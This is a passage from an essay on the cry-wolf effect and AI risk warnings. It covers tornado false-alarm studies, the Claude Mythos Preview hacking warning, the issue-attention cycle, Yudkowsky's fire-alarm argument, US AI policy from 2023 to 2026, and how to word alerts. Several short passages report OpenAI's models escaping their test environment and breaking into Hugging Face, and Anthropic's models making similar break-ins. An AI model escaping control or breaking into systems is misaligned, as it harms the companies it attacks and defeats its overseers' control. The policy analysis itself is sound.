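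Results from driving simulators are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes some studies in which frequent false alarms made drivers less responsive and others in which they had little effect. In the paper's second experiment, people ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. One earlier study found an advantage in false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

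Tornado warnings provide the best evidence from outside the laboratory. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about three quarters of the service's tornado warnings were false by that standard over one recent five-year period.

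*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The study had no data on whether people ignored warnings, so something else about those areas might explain the difference.

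Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes and give people less time. Simmons and Sutter calculated that the lives saved by fewer false alarms would roughly equal the lives lost to missed tornadoes and shorter notice. The Weather Service later raised its threshold for issuing warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons told the paper that he saw merit in cutting false alarms.

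Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of counties where a tornado or a tornado warning had just occurred and asked what they had done. The survey covered 17 events, and the calls usually came within a few weeks. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

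Yet the residents did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. Almost two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of all warnings were false. Their ratings did not predict what they did. They may have absorbed the pattern without being able to report it, or their counties may have differed in some way the survey didn't measure. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, and the people who answered were older, whiter and more often female than their neighbours.

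The survey also asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied to them. Many residents therefore distinguished a sound warning from a mistake or a deception, but their definition of a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter.

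Other researchers have found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people in the southeastern United States protected themselves. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that also found little or no cry-wolf effect.

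The effect is therefore probably real, but much weaker than in the fable. Tornado warnings keep some of their force even though most are false. But they have two advantages over warnings of an AI catastrophe: obeying one usually takes a few minutes in a basement, and real tornadoes regularly remind people why the warnings exist. Nobody knows how fast warnings lose credibility when following them is expensive and the predicted disaster has never happened.

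### The charge against AI safety advocates

At a public discussion in late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. The charge would be serious if the advocates had predicted that those systems would end the world. People who make this charge usually cite a few episodes.

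The oldest case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It then published larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Journalists turned this into the story of an AI too dangerous to release, and GPT-2 now looks weak. But OpenAI had warned of misuse, not catastrophe, and the precaution delayed one model by nine months. By the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance of serious misuse could justify such a small precaution. The warning was sound if OpenAI had reason to think there was such a chance, though the later ridicule did more harm than the loss of research.

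Critics also cite two open letters from 2023. The first, published in March, called for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. The second said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither letter gave a date for a disaster or said that existing models would cause one, so years without a disaster cannot refute them. A listener may fairly give less credit to a warning that cannot be refuted in this way.

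Proposed rules based on computing power are easier to criticise. They apply to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society placed models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations in a class that might threaten humanity's existence if their aims were badly wrong. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download. The group proposed outside audits, and wanted developers to stop work on or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". An audit may be justified at a very low probability of harm, but a withdrawal needs a much higher one. Although the 10²³ threshold wasn't a prediction, it was a poor trigger for withdrawal.

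In late 2024 a writer sympathetic to AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody supplied one that qualified. The closest was a report that the protest group StopAI had once said that every model above 10²³ operations risked rapid extinction, and had since removed the statement from its website. The writer could not confirm this. Others complained about a popular social media account. One researcher thought it had made a laboratory experiment sound like a real escape attempt, but another reader thought its posts were a fair summary.

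The search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, most of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer, and the standard excluded vague alarm, which may wear out an audience as much as a failed forecast. Still, it suggests that refuted predictions of catastrophe are rarer than the critics imply, since critics had every reason to point them out. The writer conceded that the charge will be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years.

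SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to assess models somewhat larger than any that then existed for their capacity to cause severe harm. Opponents said that people had worried about smaller models and been wrong. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten by comparing AI to an experimental drug. He thought each larger model was worth checking, even though the first few checks would probably find nothing.

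He admits making the opponents' mistake himself. In 2024 he dismissed warnings about President Biden's mental decline because similar warnings in 2020 and 2022 had seemed wrong. He thought, and still thinks, that some of the people giving them would have said the same about any opponent. But he puts the chance that a man of that age develops dementia at about 4% a year, so someone who had not looked for two years should have allowed for about 8%, whatever the accusers' motives. The false alarms had led him to stop reassessing a risk that was rising. His defence works much better for advice to check for a danger than for demands to ban a technology, because checking is far less burdensome.

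### The warning about Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics suspected hype. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an early reader who said it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model.

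Some outsiders, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), were soon able to test the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an improvement over earlier models, clearest in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

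The fullest review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and exploiting it, for example by working out the exact input that lets an intruder run commands on someone else's computer.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, either because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview or because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

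The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a far better model, the much greater amount of searching that Project Glasswing paid for, or both. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

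The best counterexample is curl, a widely used data transfer program. Experts and other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly when Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as an elite human researcher but said it had not found any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in searching for flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves reviewers a good deal of time.

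Anthropic's warning was therefore sound about exploitation but only partly supported about discovery. Commentators who had taken it seriously were divided. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to complaints that he had been too alarmist by putting the chance of overstatement at 50%. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought the model was roughly what one would expect given its greater size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had still crossed a frightening threshold.

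Sceptics also noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without any disaster. That counts somewhat against the broader alarm, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploitation than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had warned about what would happen if many people could use Mythos Preview, and it restricted access to the model. As with Y2K, this precaution removed the most direct test of whether it was needed. Epoch AI expects that wide access would probably have forced everyone to repair software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

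### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think such warnings are closer to the boy's lie than to an honest error, because a company that calls its product terrifying also makes it sound powerful. The argument revived in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said the company was gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

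Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists asked how frightening these numbers were but hardly asked where they came from. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of men so clever that only their own creations could threaten the world, and that its leaders now seem to believe it. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that works as promotion. He suspects companies also want regulation that would burden smaller rivals.

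Ball is right that building AI models doesn't make someone an authority on the probability of extinction. Hubinger's 10% is a judgement, and a reporter should ask how he reached it. Jones's list of earlier false alarms is less persuasive because it includes Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, which were failed boasts about products, not warnings. He also says that none of the feared dangers has happened, although by then models had escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

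A commercial motive doesn't show that a warning is false or insincere. In the 1880s Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse was selling, and he seems to have believed that it was dangerous. AI companies, more unusually, are warning about their own products. Some of the people giving the warnings have also given up their jobs, including Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Resigning makes a commercial motive less likely, although a departing employee may still own shares in the company.

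When a company stands to gain from a warning, listeners should rely less on its word and more on outside tests. Such tests confirmed a good part of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview. There is no comparable test for a 10% chance of extinction, so listeners can judge that claim by little except the argument and the speaker's reputation. Jones regards AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure as serious risks, but he writes that when a company announces a new catastrophe, he cannot tell whether it is real or whether the company is about to sell shares.

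## What brings attention back

In 2025 senior American officials ridiculed people who feared AI. By the summer of 2026 the same administration was asking companies to let it examine their most capable models before release, although no AI disaster had happened in between. Political scientists have long studied how neglected problems return to public attention, and the American reversal is a good test of their ideas.

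### The issue-attention cycle

In "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 article about pollution, the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, experts and campaigners know about a problem but the public ignores it. Then a crisis alarms the public, and people assume that the country can solve the problem if it tries hard enough. In the third stage, they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines because some people lose heart and others get bored. In the final stage, the problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted by Matthew Cahn).

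Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle when it hurts only a minority, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful few, and when it is dull to watch. The danger of losing control over AI has the first two features, since hardly anyone has suffered from it and hundreds of millions of people use AI products. It lacks the third because new models keep making news.

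Institutions can stay vigilant after public interest falls. A village that has stopped talking about the river may still employ the flood warden it hired after the last flood. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for similar lasting effects in the American government. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation, and sorted them by subject.

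Activity did come in waves. Two thirds of the changes in environmental agencies, for example, happened in the 1970s. But in the fields where Peters and Hogwood could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards than before. That figure probably exaggerates the difference, because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. Peters and Hogwood also found that governments usually replaced an agency instead of simply closing it. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal was creating new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s.

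### Focusing events

Downs said little about what sort of crisis starts the cycle. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a politician's personal experience that pushes a problem up the agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster*, a study of the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the term. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that his focusing events are sudden, fairly rare, and either harm a particular place or group or reveal that it could be harmed in future. Politicians and the public also learn of them at almost the same time, which leaves officials little chance to manage the news. Birkland calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will hold attention.

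The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989 held attention on oil spills. Congress had argued about spills for years, and in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to them. Interest later faded, as Downs would have expected, but the law remained. School shootings also attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event is usually not enough, and that a new law does not prove anyone has learned anything, since legislators may only be giving more money to existing programmes. Birkland (2018) urges caution about the appealing idea that an event makes the real problem clearer.

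Politicians learn about slow dangers differently from sudden ones. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one took weeks to unfold. Officials usually learn about epidemics from indicators such as case counts. A fast enough rise in these numbers, as with Ebola in 2014, can have much the same effect as a sudden shock.

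Most evidence about AI also comes as indicators, such as test scores and the length of task a model can complete. A minister can easily ignore a finding that this length doubles every seven months. But Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that harm nobody but reveal the potential for harm, so the announcement of an unexpectedly capable model could qualify.

### The argument that AGI has no fire alarm

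In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay presented in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no event will make it common knowledge that AGI is near. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If people in groups of three had acted independently, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only three of the eight groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to be seen panicking, so everyone tries to look calm and takes the others'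 calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

He argued that a fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. Everyone hears it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. In his view, people who hesitate to act on AI are mostly worried about what others will think, though they say they are uncertain about the danger.

Yudkowsky then argued that AGI would give no comparable signal, because a new technology can seem distant until just before it arrives. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. People outside the leading project know even less. Yudkowsky's examples are selective, since experts such as Herbert Simon have also expected advances too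 soon.

Yudkowsky also expected people to explain away every milestone short of AGI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude that machines were becoming intelligent or that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. At one conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive AI feat they were sure nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

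He concluded that anyone waiting for a clear sign would wait until it was too late. He also doubted that one would help much, because an institution that has ignored a good argument for years will not suddenly become competent when the evidence improves.

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of this but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by impassive actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In 1979 ten people died in the restaurant of a burning Woolworths store, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. If people often ignore alarms, hearing one can't assure anyone that everyone else thinks it is time to leave. Grace suggested that alarms may help more modestly, by giving cautious people an objective reason to point to if someone laughs at them.

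Grace argued in *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck* that embarrassment slows people down without paralysing them. As evidence accumulates, a few people speak up early and put up with the ridicule, which makes it easier for the next few. A society that believed the earth was flat could correct itself this way without any single event proving that it was round. She therefore wanted to reduce the pressure to seem unworried, and saw no need to wait for an alarm or despair of getting one. A commenter on the essay thought that the rarity of such alarms did not count against Yudkowsky, who would probably agree that they are rare. The commenter added that their rarity may itself be a serious problem, because it leaves people with no established way to create common knowledge of a danger.

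If Yudkowsky's essay is right, each new sign should leave people about as divided as before, and if Grace's is right, concern should rise gradually. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI saying that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI models can now do both, and, as he expected, experts still disagree about whether AGI is one year or several decades away. But he also thought it would remain embarrassing to say that AGI might be ten or fifteen years away until shortly before it arrived. In 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories signed a public statement about extinction, and the American president issued an order on dangerous AI models. That supports Grace, unless AGI turns out to arrive very soon after 2023.

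### American policy from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and three days later signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, and nobody in the new government had had time to study what Biden's order had achieved. The repeal therefore resulted from an election rather than from officials learning that the danger was smaller, and there is little sign that uneventful years had made them less vigilant.

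Trump administration officials spoke scornfully about AI safety concerns in 2025. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In August, shortly after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that "Doomer narratives were wrong".

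Their actions were less sweeping. In its July 2025 action plan, the administration asked the renamed centre to evaluate frontier models for risks to national security. The government had dropped the duty to report and the word "safety", but it still had people who could test a model.

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, attributes the change to the model. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. The National Security Agency used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI said they would give the government early access to new models for review by Lutnick's renamed centre.

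The officials had little reason to do Anthropic a favour. The administration was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk" because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's products while others were trying to get more agencies access to Mythos Preview. This makes it less likely that the officials had simply believed the company's advertising.

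Trump was due to sign a new order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but he called off the signing. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he had reportedly taken calls from industry leaders and from Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser. The requested time with each model was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and about a month in the final version. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Both accounts may be right, since changing one number would leave the text nearly identical.

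Trump signed the order without ceremony on 2 June. The table compares its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), with Biden's order.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until officials set a better test | Those whose hacking ability passes a threshold set by the director of the NSA |
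| Dangers that make a model count | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers must do | Report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of safety tests | Nothing, though they may offer the government up to 30 days' access |
| Government permission to release a model | Not required | Not required, and the order gives no authority to require it |

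News reports described some of these terms imprecisely. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* says the 30 days come before a model's public release. In the official text, they come before its release to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together, so the public could wait longer. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, Cameron (2026) calls Biden's approach voluntary too. The pledges Biden obtained from companies in 2023 were voluntary, but his order made reporting compulsory.

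Cameron's headline and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), which appeared on the same day, are both fair, though they seem to contradict each other. The administration had changed its attitude a great deal but imposed no new duty on any developer. Its order was better designed than Biden's in one respect, because it proposed to measure what a model can do, while Biden's relied on the amount of computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to that.

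Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary scheme. On Monday 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was ready but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government still had not published it in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in the online journal Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments.

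Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which implies that a voluntary scheme can work like a licence. A company that sells to the government, and has watched officials try to blacklist Anthropic, may not feel free to decline an invitation. But if the government's power rests on such pressure, outsiders cannot easily tell how much care officials are taking, and officials can stop using that power without telling anyone.

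### The summits and the British institute

International meetings on AI changed their names over the same years.

| Summit | Date | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Investment, public benefit and sustainability |
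| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Economic development and wider access to AI |

At the Bletchley Park summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The British government complained partly that the statement did too little about national security, while US Vice President Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation.

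This looks like Downs's cycle, with alarm in 2023 and then less attention as time passed without a disaster. But each host also chose themes that suited it. France wanted investment in its AI companies, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. The work started at the first summit also continued after the agenda changed. Governments had commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley Park, and a new edition came out shortly before the New Delhi meeting. Mythos Preview appeared two months after that meeting, too late for the summits to respond to it.

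Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The government told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. Its work narrowed, but it continued to test frontier models, including Mythos Preview. Both it and its American counterpart fit Peters and Hogwood's finding that governments rename and redirect agencies more often than they close them. Anyone who judged vigilance by the institutions' names would have wrongly concluded that both countries had largely given up testing AI for danger.

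### The break-in at Hugging Face

The harm came after the policy had changed. The press had mostly reported on people using AI to attack computers until July 2026, when OpenAI's models left the environment where the company meant to keep them and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

The incident meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the damage was limited, and it fell on technology companies, which have less electoral influence than the residents of a flooded town. Anthropic's similar break-ins fit his definition less well, because the company itself took months to discover them.

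Developers reacted first. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and extended its monitoring, and its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The effect on the government is harder to establish. Officials finished their framework on the first working day after a deadline Trump set in June, so the incident does not explain the timing, although it may have influenced the contents. A further executive order and an industry accord followed on 29 September. By then Anthropic had disclosed several incidents of its own, and the dates alone cannot show which event mattered most.

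People who wanted a longer slowdown met resistance. Downs's third stage, when people realize what solving a problem would require them to give up, helps explain why. Showing a finished model to the government delays a developer by a few weeks at most, and it can train the next model in the meantime. But a developer that stopped training could fall behind its competitors. Trump had already raised this objection at the national level in May, when he refused to endanger the lead over China, and Anthropic had cited its competitors in February when it gave up its commitment to pause.

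### What moved policy

A demonstration of capability best explains the American reversal of 2026. The president and his party were the same as in 2025, and they still disliked regulation. In December 2025 Trump had signed an order against state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats that order as the background to the June order. In April, the month Mythos Preview appeared, the press reported that his officials were pressing legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. Biden's order had also followed a leap in capability, with ChatGPT and GPT-4, without a disaster.

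Harm explains less of the renewed attention than publicity and direct experience do. State-linked hackers were using AI in real attacks by the end of 2025, yet the federal government responded that winter by trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Those attacks were scattered and most people never heard of them, whereas Mythos Preview was a single named product that became widely known all at once. Officials could also try it on their own software, which is close to the personal experience that Kingdon included among focusing events.

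A change of staff fully explains the revocation of 2025 and may have contributed to the reversal of 2026. Sacks left his post shortly before the reversal, but his reported phone call in May suggests that he still had influence. Foreign rules seem to have mattered least. American officials considered a review process like the one Britain was developing, but there is no sign that the European Union's AI Act prompted them to act. Platformer also mentions a public backlash against data centres, which was making the administration's enthusiasm for AI unpopular with its own voters. With only one reversal to study, nobody can cleanly separate these influences.

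The published response covered only the danger that officials had just seen. Trump's June order defines dangerous models entirely by their hacking ability. It sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Agencies are to strengthen their own computer defences, and prosecutors are to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also describes the risk as models that can find and exploit flaws with little human help. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, both of which Biden's order had covered.

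The order would not have prevented the July incident either. It treats AI as a tool that criminals and foreign states might use, and it lets the government see a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's models escaped during the company's own tests, and a developer may run such tests long before it offers a model to anyone.

Narrow responses are normal. The Exxon Valdez led to a law about oil spills, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 to new airport security. By that standard, Mythos Preview worked somewhat like a fire alarm, but only for hacking. It gave officials who had mocked the whole subject an objective reason to act on one part of it, much as Grace thought alarms do. It didn't produce agreement about when AGI would arrive, the question in Yudkowsky's essay.

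The response to the Exxon Valdez was also more durable because Congress wrote it into law, and it remained in force after people lost interest in oil spills. Trump's order of June 2026 has the same legal standing as Biden's, which lasted less than fifteen months.

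## Warning repeatedly without losing credibility

Attention to AI risk returned in 2026 but could fade again, and people who fear the danger will have to keep warning about it. Even if they are right about the odds, no disaster will follow most of their warnings. Whether officials take the next warning seriously depends partly on how advocates worded the last one and what they said once the period it covered had passed.

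### Stating the probability

The simplest way to qualify a warning is to attach a probability to it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether this protects trust when many warnings are false. They had 354 students play the manager of a road-salting company. On each of 60 winter nights, a student could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

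Most of the students received advice from a computer program, which the researchers set to recommend salt at different probabilities. About half of those students also saw the probability. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's dissertation (2014), gives the full results.

| Chance of frost at which the program advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Trust with advice only | Trust with advice and probability |
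|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust or choices, and it tripled the number of missed frosts. Showing students the probability of frost along with the advice helped more. Across all four settings, students who saw the probability gave an average trust rating of 2.74, compared with 2.49 for those who saw only advice, and they followed the advice more closely. Their choices had an expected cost of $1,002 a night instead of $1,052. Perfect choices would have cost $920, so showing the probability removed over a third of the avoidable loss. But trust remained low in every group, and the study can't show how people would react if 95% of warnings were false.

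Stating the probability worked badly as a warning of a single rare disaster. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 286 students faced one night with a chance of extreme cold. Protection cost $2,000 and going without it risked a $12,000 penalty, so it was worth buying whenever the chance was above about 17%. When the chance was 31%, only 29% of the students who saw that number bought protection, compared with 83% of those who saw only a forecast temperature. A third group learned that the odds of such cold were 13.5 times greater than on a typical winter night, and 91% of them bought it. But when the chance was only 10%, too low to justify buying protection, 41% of the students who saw the odds in this form still bought it.

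A warning of an AI catastrophe is more like the warning about the night of extreme cold than the warnings about ordinary frosts, because listeners haven't seen a series of similar cases that would teach them what a 10% chance means. There is also no equivalent of a century of weather records from which to calculate the 10%.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared forecasts stated as probabilities with flat recommendations. In each of 100 rounds, subjects chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a larger loss. Flat recommendations worked better when the best choice was the one people would have made without a forecast. Probabilities were better at getting people to change that choice, partly because flat advice to change it suffered more from the cry-wolf effect. Giving people both captured most of the benefits. Explaining how the advice had been worked out did not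 have the same benefit as giving the probability.

### Graded alert levels

In March 2002 the United States introduced a five-colour terrorism scale, from green (low risk) to red (severe risk). In *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen explain that officials never published what evidence would justify each colour, although a government plan from January 2001 had done so in detail. Up to mid-2007 the level never fell below yellow, the middle of the scale, and it rose to orange eight times. When they raised it to orange in May 2003, officials named nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges and banks as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons.

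Schneier (2011), in *Why Terror Alert Codes Never Made Sense*, adds that attacks happened more often at yellow than at orange, the higher level. This is weak evidence against the scale, since the level was usually yellow and an orange alert may have deterred attackers. A task force whose views are recorded in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) pointed to a clearer fault: officials could raise the level but had no real system for lowering it. It thought the scale had worked reasonably well for police and emergency services, who were in constant touch with the Department of Homeland Security, but poorly for the public.

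The US government replaced its colour-coded terrorism alerts in 2011. Each alert under the new system has an expiry date, and officials no longer issue blanket warnings, according to ANSI's *New National Terrorism Advisory System Goes into Effect* (2011). Four years later they had not issued a single alert, and Grossman judged the new system as broken as the old one in *The Problem of Warning* (2015). Issuing no alerts may have been correct if no specific threat arose, but people can't learn whether to trust a warning system that never issues warnings.

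Volcanologists also use graded alerts, often with colours. Between 1990 and 2013, 194 eruptions began at 60 volcanoes with such scales. Observatories had raised the alert appropriately before only 19% of them. In 39% of cases they never raised it, and in another 39% they raised it only after the eruption had started. They did better before large eruptions and where they had more instruments. About a third of the alerts they raised were not followed by an eruption, though the volcano had usually shown signs of unrest.

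Outsiders can count these failures in volcano alerts, and scientists can correct them. Many observatories publish the earthquake activity, gas emissions or ground swelling that each alert level implies, and the areas people should leave. When Mount Asama in Japan erupted in 2019 without the usual signs, scientists worked out why and revised the volcano's alert criteria in 2024. Officials who issued terrorism alerts, by contrast, kept most of their evidence secret, so the public could not tell an unlucky alert from a careless or politically motivated one.

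AI companies that grade the dangers of their models could follow the volcanologists by publishing which test results move a model up or down a level. They would also have to replace tests that have become too easy, because once models get the top score, a test can't measure further increases in their abilities.

### Conditional warnings

A conditional warning has the form "if a system can do X, then Y becomes possible". A year without Y is no evidence against the warning if no system could do X that year, just as a dry summer is no evidence against a warning that a road is dangerous in snow. Anthropic's warning about wide access to Claude Mythos Preview was conditional.

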